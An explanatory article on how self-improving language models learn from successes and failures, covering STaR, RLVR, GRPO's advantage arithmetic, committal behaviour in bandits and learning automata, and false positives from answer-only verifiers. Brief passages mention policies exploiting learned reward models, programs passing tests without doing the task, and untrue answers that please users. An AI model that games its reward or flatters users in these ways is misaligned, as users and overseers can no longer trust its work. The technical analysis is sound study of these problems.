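# Learning from successes and from corrected failures in self-improving AI systems

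## How a system learns from its own attempts

A self-improving AI system attempts a task, has its attempts judged, and uses the judgments to change its later behaviour. In most research on this subject, the system is a language model, a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write an answer, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the model will usually give different answers if it gets the same problem twice.

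A model's policy is the probability distribution over outputs that it assigns to a given input. An attempt, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete output drawn from the policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training loop. The system samples attempts at a problem, a verifier scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjusted model then makes new attempts. Some agents leave the weights unchanged and instead store a record of past attempts to read before the next task, but the rest of the loop is the same.

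The verifier can be a person or another model, but work on reasoning relies heavily on mechanical checks, which take little compute. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the main kinds: comparing a final answer with a known one, running generated code against tests, and checking a constraint such as output format. An answer check tests only the final answer, so it accepts a correct one regardless of how the attempt reached it.

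Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. Much of the difference between training methods is in how they handle the six failed attempts, since it is fairly clear what to do with the two successful ones.

### Success-only training: STaR

An early approach for reasoning tasks was to discard the six. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted models to write out their intermediate steps, called a rationale, before answering. Human-written rationales are expensive, so the researchers had the model produce its own. They started with a pretrained model, a large set of problems with known answers but no rationales, and around ten worked examples. In one example, the question is where a shopper puts grapes just before checking out. The rationale is that the answer must be a place that holds groceries before payment, so the answer is the grocery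 cart.

Leaving out one extra step, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Place the worked examples in front of each problem and have the current model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the answer matches the known one. Otherwise discard it.
3. Fine-tune the model on what remains, meaning train it further so that each accepted rationale becomes more probable, token by token.
4. Attempt the problems again with the new model, and continue until performance stops improving.

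Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original pretrained model to guard against overfitting, so only the accepted rationales carry over from one round to the next. The procedure assumes that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones.

Zelikman and colleagues also wrote the procedure as an approximate form of reinforcement learning. For problem $x_i$ with known answer $y_i$, the model samples a rationale $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$, and the update follows

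$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

The term $\nabla \log p$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every failure drops out of the sum. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing, and progress ends once the model stops solving new problems. (The extra step addresses this by showing the model the right answer as a hint.)

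STaR used one attempt per problem, which the model generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Later versions sample several attempts and keep every correct one, which many papers call rejection fine-tuning. On the algebra problem, rejection fine-tuning would train on the two correct attempts and ignore the other six.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The common method now is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *MInTRL* (2026) describes as a central approach to training models for complex reasoning, particularly in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward, and in RLVR the reward is the verifier's verdict expressed as a number. Some papers use 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, while *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia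 and colleagues, 2025) uses +1 and −1. Every token in an attempt receives the same reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on 32 questions per step with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts per step. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and to following the prescribed format. A rule checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and test cases checked code. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. To train the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, it also filtered sampled attempts and fine-tuned on the result between two stages of reinforcement learning. Success-only training and RLVR are therefore often parts of the same pipeline.

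To see how a failure enters the update, take the basic policy-gradient rule, in which $R$ is the reward of attempt $y$ at problem $x$, and $\pi$ is the policy:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The baseline $b$ is a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward $R$, and the difference $R - b$ is the advantage. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline, this is STaR's rule, and failed attempts contribute nothing to the update. With a baseline between 0 and 1, successes have a positive advantage and failures a negative one, so the update also lowers the probability of failed attempts.

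Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, restate the standard result that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces its noise. If a system could draw unlimited attempts from its current policy (on-policy learning) before every small step, success-only training and training with a baseline would make the same change to the weights. In practice, a system draws a handful of attempts per problem and often takes several steps on the same batch, so the later steps use attempts from a slightly older policy (off-policy learning). Differences between the methods must come from departures like these or from changes to the objective.

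### Eight attempts, two correct

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the usual way to choose the baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of comparable size to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. GRPO drops the second model. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

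$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group differ. For two successes in eight attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, since the formula removes any shift or change of scale in the rewards.

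Two successes at 1.73 add up to about 3.46, and so do six failures at 0.58. The same balance holds for any mixed group:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total weight on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

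Mroueh gives the general form. If a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer outcome gets the larger weight in absolute value. The totals for successes and failures are equal in size because the mean is subtracted, with or without the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would assign +0.75 and −0.25 in the example, for totals of +1.5 and −1.5. The division changes how much one problem counts relative to another.

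Bay and Yearick show that for right-or-wrong rewards the whole GRPO update for one problem reduces to

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $k$ is the number of successes, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that would make the successes and the failures more likely. The update moves toward the average success and away from the average failure. The multiplier $\sigma$ is 0.433 in the example and peaks at 0.5 for an even split. (The formula leaves aside two common safeguards, a limit on how far one update can shift the policy and a penalty for drifting from a reference model.)

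If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the reward produces no update, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that all $G$ attempts in a group have the same outcome is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, that is about 10 percent for a problem with a 25 percent success rate and about 66 percent for a problem with a 5 percent success rate. A failure therefore contributes to the GRPO update only if another attempt in its group succeeded. On the hardest problems, GRPO usually learns nothing from failures, as is the case with STaR.

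### What a system can do with a failure

Discarding a failure gives it a coefficient of zero. This is simple, stable and compatible with ordinary fine-tuning software, but the system uses computation on attempts it never trains on.

A system can instead penalise the failure by lowering its probability. Machine-learning researchers call this negative reinforcement, although in psychology the phrase means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. Zhu and colleagues split the RLVR objective into a sum over correct outputs and a sum over incorrect ones, which lets them train a model on either part alone. Because probabilities add up to one, whatever the failed attempt loses goes to other outputs, but the penalty does not identify which of those are right.

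Contrasting a failure with a success requires both for the same problem. Direct preference optimization, a widely used method for training on pairs, raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The pairs can also train a separate verifier instead of the model that solves the problems. V-STaR, a successor to STaR, does this with pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Contrasting overlaps with penalising. GRPO penalises each failure, but the formula from Bay and Yearick shows that its updates add up to a contrast between successes and failures.

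The remaining option is to correct the failure, which takes more information than the verdict that the attempt was wrong. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes one procedure in which a stronger model reads the wrong attempt alongside a reference solution and writes an analysis of the error. The original model then tries again, given its wrong attempt and the analysis. Correction needs an outside source of knowledge, here a stronger model and a reference solution, and that source may be expensive or unavailable for the problems where it would help most.

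### Three senses of imbalance

The claim that a system learns "mostly from success" can refer to the number of successes and failures it uses, the weight each kind receives, or the information each kind carries. The claim can be true by one of these measures and false by another. Under GRPO, the six failed attempts at the algebra problem outnumber the two successes and receive the same total weight, but each failure probably carries less information than a success about how to solve the problem.

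Success-only training leaves out every failed attempt, and it also creates an imbalance between problems. If the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves seven times adds seven attempts to the training set, while one it solves once adds only one. The training data therefore favor problems the model already solves well. Ding and colleagues consider this imbalance the method's central weakness.

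The relative weight of successes and failures depends on the training objective, and seemingly minor choices can shift it. *DAPO* (2025) filters out groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard problems this filter amplifies penalties far more than rewards. If a problem has a 5 percent success rate and is attempted in groups of eight, a success almost always shares its group with a failure, so the filter barely affects successes. A failure shares its group with a success only about 30 percent of the time. The filter removes the other 70 percent of failures, all of which had an advantage of zero, and this raises the average penalty per failure to about 3.3 times its previous value. Within each mixed group, the total reward and total penalty are still equal.

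A correct attempt shows a complete route to an accepted answer, whereas a failed one rules out a single route among a vast number. How much information a failure provides depends on the task. A wrong answer to a true-or-false question reveals the right one, while a wrong answer to a problem whose answer could be any integer from 0 to 999 eliminates one candidate in a thousand. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the RLVR signal shows that an attempt failed but not where the error is. An attempt with nine sound steps and one slip gets the same penalty on all ten. Successes have a similar problem, since any unnecessary steps taken before reaching the right answer are also reinforced. A corrected failure can show where the error occurred, for example that the minus sign disappeared in the third line.

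### Pass@k and entropy

Researchers compare pass@1 with pass@k at a larger $k$ to tell whether training has made a model better at finding solutions or merely more consistent. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. With eight attempts, the first stays at 50 percent, while the second reaches $1 - 0.5^8$, or 99.6 percent.

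To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers usually draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is about 0.46 and pass@4 is about 0.79. Pass@7 is 1 because only six attempts failed, so any seven must include a correct one. Putting the observed rate into $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$ gives only 0.68 for pass@4. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, while the formula with combinations is unbiased.

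Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, whether or not the outputs are correct:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

If a model chooses among four methods with equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits. If it chooses one method 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and it is zero if the model always chooses the same method. Zhu and colleagues track entropy during training as a sign of lost diversity. Papers generally compute it over the next token and average over positions, so it is an imperfect proxy for variety of method, because two wordings of one proof raise it just as two different proofs do. High entropy also doesn't show that the methods are correct, since a model that chooses evenly among four wrong methods also has an entropy of 2 bits.

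## Why reinforcing only successes can settle on a worse method

Every attempt either succeeds or fails, so the probabilities of success and failure on a problem add up to one. If the first is $P$, the second is $1-P$, and any change to the weights that raises $P$ lowers $1-P$ by exactly the same amount. The gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights has the largest effect, is therefore the same for both aims:

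$$\nabla P = -\nabla(1-P).$$

In some proofs and simulations, a rule that mostly reinforces successes settles permanently on the worse of two options, even though training on successes alone and penalising failures alone produce the same average update. This can happen partly because a system draws only a few attempts before each update, then draws the next ones from the changed policy.

### One average, two kinds of sample

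Suppose a model can give three outputs to a problem. A and B are correct and have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, while C is wrong and has probability 0.6. The model computes these probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output's score, called a logit, and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Raising one logit makes that output more likely and the others less likely.

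Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, write the exact gradient for the logit of output $a$ as $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $r(a)$ is the reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If successes earn 1 and failures 0, the average is 0.4, and the logits change by

- A: $0.3 \times (1 - 0.4) = +0.18$
- B: $0.1 \times (1 - 0.4) = +0.06$
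- C: $0.6 \times (0 - 0.4) = -0.24$

If successes earn 0 and failures −1, the average is −0.6. A then gets $0.3 \times 0.6 = +0.18$, B gets $+0.06$ and C gets $0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24$, which is the same update. (Both rules favour A over B, although both outputs are correct, because the formula multiplies by the current probability.)

The update from a single draw can look quite different from this average. When the system draws an output and reinforces it, that output's logit rises by one minus its probability, and the logit of every other output falls by that output's own probability. A penalty lowers the drawn output's logit and raises the others by the same amounts.

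| Output drawn | Chance | Change to A, B, C if only successes count | Change to A, B, C if only failures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | +0.7, −0.1, −0.6 | none |
| B | 0.1 | −0.3, +0.9, −0.6 | none |
| C | 0.6 | none | +0.3, +0.1, −0.4 |

Weighting each row by its probability and adding the rows gives +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24 in both columns. But reinforcing A lowers the logit of B, which is also correct, while penalising C raises the logits of both A and B. When A is reinforced with a small step, B's probability hardly changes, because C's logit falls further than B's, but B still becomes less likely relative to A. With a step of size one, B's probability drops from 10 percent to just under 9.

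Under the success-only rule, drawing A widens the gap between the logits of A and B by 0.8, and drawing B narrows it by 1.2. Under the failure-only rule, each draw of C widens it by 0.2. Both rules widen the gap by an average of 0.12 per draw, but the standard deviation is 0.57 under the success-only rule and 0.10 under the failure-only rule. Which correct output the model comes to prefer therefore depends much more on chance if it learns only from successes.

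### Where the equality breaks

A batch of eight draws from this policy has about a 41 percent chance of containing at least one A and no B. For such a batch with three A's and five C's, the average change to B's logit over the eight draws is about -0.04 under the success-only rule and about +0.06 under the failure-only rule. If the policy stayed fixed, batches containing B would offset the success-only rule's decrease in the long run. But the next batch is drawn from the updated policy, in which B is less likely relative to A and so has a slightly lower chance of catching up.

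Discarding failures can also change how much each problem counts in training. If a pipeline keeps the same number of accepted attempts for every problem, it in effect divides each problem's update by its success rate. A problem with a 5 percent success rate then counts 20 times as much as in the plain average, and one with a 95 percent success rate counts about 1.05 times as much. Keeping the same number of failures per problem would instead favor problems with high success rates. This reweighting doesn't change the direction of any single problem's update, but the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so the direction of the combined update changes.

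The two rules differ more with repeated steps on one batch. Fine-tuning on the three A's for long enough pushes the probability of A toward one and that of B toward zero, since B does not appear in the accepted data. Penalising the same five C's repeatedly can keep lowering C's probability indefinitely, and the logarithm in the update keeps pushing it down even when C has almost vanished. With fresh draws this would not happen, because the system would stop drawing C.

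Systems that reuse batches therefore usually clip their updates, meaning that an attempt stops contributing once its probability has moved by a set fraction. Take a limit of 20 percent for illustration. Reinforcement can carry A from 0.30 to 0.36 and B from 0.10 to 0.12, for a total success probability of 0.48. A penalty can take C from 0.60 down to 0.48, which leaves 0.52 for the correct outputs. The limit is also tightest, in absolute terms, for an unlikely success like B. (Language-model training usually applies the limit to each token, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.)

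### Committal behaviour

In the example so far, a success-only rule can neglect B, but it never reinforces C. A system can settle on a worse method only if that method sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model can tackle a kind of problem by one method that works 80 percent of the time or by another that works 60 percent of the time. Each success with the second method makes the model more likely to use it again, and failures don't reduce that likelihood.

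Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the general pattern in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward for it. If the reward exceeds the baseline, the update makes the chosen action more likely, even if another action would have earned more reward. With a low baseline, most updates do this, so the learner repeats whatever it happened to try, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most updates lower the probability of the action just tried, which slows learning but makes the learner less likely to get stuck.

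In their simplest test, Chung and colleagues used two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so each draw makes the learner more likely to choose that arm again, even if it is the worse one. They ran the learner 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 percent. The learner also settled on an arm sooner with larger steps.

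The learner in this test used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the ordinary gradient to take account of how the policy responds to a change in its parameters. For a softmax policy, the rescaled update changes only the logit of the chosen action, by

$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ the baseline. Suppose the learner starts with even odds and a step size of 1, and draws the worse arm first. Its logit rises by $1/0.5 = 2$, which cuts the probability of the better arm from 50 to about 12 percent. A second draw of the worse arm cuts it to about 4 percent, and a third to 1.5 percent. Multiplying together the chances of drawing the worse arm every time gives about 0.41. So at this (very large) step size, the learner has roughly a 41 percent chance of never trying the better arm at all. Chung and colleagues prove that the chance is above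 zero for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size.

Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem in this test, since drawing the better arm then raises its probability and drawing the worse arm lowers that arm's probability. A good baseline is harder to find with three arms. Chung and colleagues used arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and started the policy with probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 percent, respectively, so it usually chose the worst arm at first.

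Baselines are usually used to reduce noise, so the researchers computed the least noisy baseline and compared it with two others, one 0.5 higher and one 0.5 lower, which are as noisy as each other. In 15 runs with each, the higher baseline always led to the best arm, but the lower one sometimes led to the 0.7 arm. Some runs with the least noisy baseline also ended at 0.7. With the average reward, a more common baseline, every run reached the best arm, though slowly. Part of the effect comes from the policy's unfavourable start. When the policy started with equal probabilities instead, the least noisy baseline and the average reward both did very well, and only the low baseline still failed in some runs.

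Minimising noise is the wrong way to choose a baseline, because the least noisy baseline can reinforce a worse arm. With equal starting probabilities, that baseline is about 0.57. The second arm's reward is 0.7, so it has an advantage of +0.13 and becomes more likely each time it is drawn. As it becomes more common, the least noisy baseline falls toward 0.5 and the arm's advantage grows. A baseline of 0.85 would give the three arms advantages of +0.15, −0.15 and −0.85, so every draw of any arm would favour the best one. Chung and colleagues prove that a fixed baseline anywhere between the best and second-best rewards leads natural policy gradient to the best arm with probability one, even though it is noisier. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the best arm's reward is, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

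### What is proved for the ordinary gradient

The theorems showing these convergence failures are about natural policy gradient. For ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the learner reaches the better arm of a two-armed bandit with any bounded baseline, if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Mei and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of actions with fixed positive rewards, the probability that it remains short of the best reward goes to zero.

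Neither result guarantees that the learner will find the best arm soon. Chung and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient with a negative baseline could also stay near a worse arm for as long as they ran it. They also tested it on a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 0.8 nearby and a goal worth 1 farther away. Low baselines led to faster convergence, sometimes permanently to the nearer goal, while very high baselines added noise and hurt performance. In a larger grid with four rooms, the ordinary gradient showed little difference between high and low baselines until the researchers rescaled them. The higher baseline then kept the policy more varied, but that policy earned less reward. The researchers write that the differences between the two kinds of gradient are not fully understood.

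The natural gradient still matters in practice, since Mei and colleagues describe it as the prototype for proximal policy optimization, from which GRPO descends. But a bandit has a separate logit for each arm, while a language model computes all its outputs from shared weights, so the proofs point to a possible failure in language models without establishing that it happens. Experiments that train on only one kind of attempt test this more directly.

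### How fast is too fast

Mei and colleagues turned the idea of committal behaviour into a number. Imagine that the learner draws the same action $a$ at every step, forever, and watch how fast the probability of everything else disappears. The committal rate is the largest power of $1/t$ that this probability keeps up with:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\alpha}\left[1 - \pi_t(a)\right] < \infty\right\}.$$

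Here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not the step size. If the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t$, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite, and if it does not approach zero, the rate is 0.

A rate of 1 is the dividing line, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let the probability of trying anything else at step $t$ be $1/(t+1)$. The chance of drawing the same action for $n$ steps in a row is then

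$$\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \cdots \times \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

which goes to zero, so the learner is certain to try something else eventually. If the probability is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the corresponding product levels off at one half. The learner then has an even chance of never trying anything else, no matter how long it runs.

Mei and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, because each draw adds at least a fixed amount to the logit of the chosen action. It converges much faster than ordinary policy gradient when it can use the exact gradient, but when it works from samples, the same speed can make it settle on a worse action. The researchers also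 show that no method can both be certain of reaching the best action and have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$, unless it has outside information that separates good actions from bad.

A low committal rate does not guarantee success. If the baseline is above the best available reward, the learner penalises every action it tries, making that action less likely. The rate is then 0 for all actions, and the policy keeps shifting among them indefinitely instead of locking in to one.

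Using the policy's own average reward as the baseline avoids both extremes. When a worse action dominates, the average reward is almost equal to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero and further draws add little to its logit. If the learner draws a better action, that action has a positive advantage. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline reduces the committal rate of natural policy gradient from infinity to 1, and that the learner then reaches the best action with probability one. The random fluctuations remain unbounded in size with or without the baseline, so noise reduction cannot explain why it works.

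The guaranteed outcome can take a very long time to reach. In one simulation in the same work, the best of 20 actions had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95, with very noisy rewards. The policy began with 88 percent of its probability on the second-best action and took about eight million steps to move away from it. The proof also assumes access to the policy's exact average reward, whereas GRPO estimates it from a handful of attempts at each problem. So although GRPO uses the right type of baseline, the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

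### Reward-inaction and reward-penalty

The same problem appears in a much older literature on learning automata, simple devices that keep a probability for each action and adjust it in response to rewards or penalties. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule called linear reward-inaction, which learns only from success. If an action with probability $p$ succeeds, its probability becomes $p + \alpha(1-p)$, and the other probabilities shrink so that the total stays 1. If the action fails, nothing changes. The rule always ends up choosing one action with probability 1, sometimes the wrong one.

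Take the two methods with success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and let $p$ be the probability of the better one. In one step, $p$ rises by $\alpha(1-p)$ if the automaton tries the better method and succeeds, and it falls by $\alpha p$ if the automaton tries the worse one and succeeds. The average change is

$$0.8\,p \cdot \alpha(1-p) - 0.6\,(1-p)\cdot \alpha p = 0.2\,\alpha\,p(1-p).$$

This is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so on average the rule always moves toward the better method. It can still settle on the worse one, because each success of the worse method multiplies $p$ by $1-\alpha$, so a run of them shrinks $p$ exponentially. Mei and colleagues found this kind of commitment unsafe.

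Linear reward-penalty also learns from failures. In the form given in *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013), a failed action's probability falls from $p$ to $(1-b)p$, and the other actions split the lost probability equally. In the symmetric version, $b$ equals the step size for rewards. Reward-penalty never locks in because, as *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (2015) notes, it has no absorbing states, which are points the automaton can never leave.

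It never stops choosing the worse method either. With two actions, $p$ now rises if the better method succeeds or the worse one fails, and falls in the other two cases. Collecting the terms gives an average change of

$$\alpha\,(0.4 - 0.6\,p),$$

which is zero at $p = 2/3$. The automaton hovers around that point and chooses the better method two thirds of the time. Its average success rate is $\tfrac23 \times 0.8 + \tfrac13 \times 0.6 \approx 0.73$, whereas choosing at random would give 0.70 and always choosing the better method would give 0.80. (*Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (2026) credits this kind of resting point to McLaren.)

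This happens because, when the probability of choosing a method is close to 1, a failure lowers that probability far more than a success raises it. At $p = 0.95$ and a step size of 0.1, a success of the better method adds 0.005 to its probability and a failure subtracts 0.095. Its probability therefore cannot stay near 0.95, even if the method succeeds 80 percent of the time.

Making penalties smaller than rewards moves the resting point. If penalties are a fraction $\rho$ of the size of rewards, the average change is proportional to

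$$0.2\,p(1-p) + \rho\left[0.4\,(1-p)^2 - 0.2\,p^2\right],$$

and for small steps this gives the following:

| What the automaton learns from | Share of choices that go to the better method | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 50% | 0.70 |
| Failures only | 59% | 0.72 |
| Successes and failures equally | 67% | 0.73 |
| Failures at a tenth of the weight | 91% | 0.78 |
| Failures at a hundredth of the weight | 99% | 0.80 |

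Giving more weight to successes than to failures is therefore often an advantage for these automata. Zhang, Granmo and colleagues note in *A formal proof of the ε-optimality of absorbing continuous pursuit algorithms* that reward-inaction and the version with very small penalties both give more weight to rewards, and that both are ε-optimal in any environment whose success rates stay fixed. A rule is ε-optimal if a suitable step size can bring its chance of converging to the best action as close to one as desired. In the example, reward-inaction does better on average than symmetric reward-penalty unless it locks onto the worse method more than a third of the time.

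Penalties alone do not explain the two-thirds result. *E-Optimal Discretized Linear Reward-Penalty Learning Automata* (Oommen and Christensen, 1987) proves that a version in which the probability moves in equal steps, instead of in proportion to its current value, is ε-optimal whenever the best action fails less than half the time, as it does here. Some nonlinear reward-penalty rules also converge toward a single action. According to *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, these rules change the other actions' probabilities in proportion to their current values instead of spreading the lost probability evenly.

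Policy gradient with a baseline doesn't have the two-thirds problem either. With or without penalties, its average update on the logit of the better method is proportional to $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which never changes sign. A penalty's effect depends on where the rule moves the probability it takes away, and on how large the penalty is compared with a reward at the same point. Learning only from failures is also a weak strategy for automata. Oommen (1985), in *Absorbing and Ergodic Discretized Two Action Learning Automata*, proves that a discretised version of that rule never locks in, but claims only that it is expedient, the field's term for doing better than random choice.

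### What small steps cure

Smaller steps make reward-inaction safer because no short run of luck can move the policy far. For the 0.8 and 0.6 methods, starting from even odds, a standard small-step approximation gives the chance of locking onto the worse one as

$$\Pr(\text{worse}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.29/\alpha}}.$$

This comes to about 19 percent at a step size of 0.2, 5 percent at 0.1 and 0.3 percent at 0.05. Smaller steps also make learning slower. Moving from even odds to 99 percent on the better method takes about $23/\alpha$ attempts on average, or roughly 115, 230 and 460 for the three step sizes. Some chance of lock-in remains at any fixed step size, as it does for natural policy gradient with a negative baseline.

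Smaller steps do not change where symmetric reward-penalty settles. The step size cancels out of the equation that gives two thirds, so reducing it only keeps the automaton closer to that value. Slow learning therefore reduces the effect of luck but not the bias in the rule. It is also hard to apply when a system fine-tunes at length on a small set of accepted attempts, as success-only pipelines often do, because each round is then a large step and any early accident carries over into the next.

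Another remedy is to keep trying every action. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with any bounded baseline if the learner samples actions from a separate distribution that gives each one enough probability, and corrects its updates for the difference between that distribution and its policy. The minimum probability may shrink over time, but only more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$.

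*Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (Hassan, Oommen and Yazidi, 2022) does something similar for reward-inaction by keeping every probability between a floor and a ceiling. The rule still ignores failures, but it can no longer lock in. With a floor of 1 percent and a ceiling of 99 percent, the probability of choosing the better of the two methods would settle at about 96 percent. Hassan and colleagues say that automata that lock in suit environments that stay the same, while automata that don't lock in suit environments that change. An automaton with all its probability on one method would never try the other, even if the other had become better.

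If lock-in is a matter of luck, restarting training also helps. Mei and colleagues show that keeping the best of enough independent runs of natural policy gradient makes the probability of failure as small as desired, while each successful run still converges quickly. At the 22 percent failure rate that Chung and colleagues measured for their largest step size, three independent runs would all fail about 1 percent of the time. Choosing the best run requires a verifier that can distinguish the better method from the worse.

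## Accepted attempts that are wrong

A verifier that checks only final answers often can't distinguish a good method from a bad one. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to work out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The model correctly added the gifts to get $45. It then wrote that Betty needs $200 in total, wrote in the next line that she needs $50, and subtracted 45 from 50 to get the right answer, $5. The $200 is wrong and isn't used to reach the answer, but a system that trains only on successful attempts trains on that line too.

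A false positive is an attempt that the verifier accepts although its reasoning or behaviour is wrong. Examples include lucky guesses, programs that pass the tests without doing the task and, if user approval is the verifier, untrue answers that please the user.

### How many accepted attempts are wrong

Suppose a model solves a problem properly in a share $s$ of its attempts, and the verifier accepts all of these. The verifier also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong attempts. Of all attempts, $s$ are then right and accepted, and $f(1-s)$ are wrong and accepted. The share of false positives among the accepted attempts is

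$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s + f(1-s)}.$$

If the verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong attempts, 1,000 attempts at a problem give the following on average:

| Solve rate | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 83% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 25% | 250 | 37.5 | 13% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 4.8% |
| 80% | 800 | 10 | 1.2% |

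In success-only data, accepted attempts are most likely to be wrong on hard problems, mainly because right attempts at them are so scarce. From the top row to the bottom row, the number of wrong accepted attempts falls fivefold, while the number of right ones grows 80-fold.

A stricter verifier doesn't necessarily help. If it accepts only a share $t$ of the right attempts, the ratio of wrong to right attempts in the accepted data is

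$$\frac{f}{t} \times \frac{1-s}{s},$$

so a change that halves both $f$ and $t$ leaves the data exactly as contaminated as before, and there is less of it.

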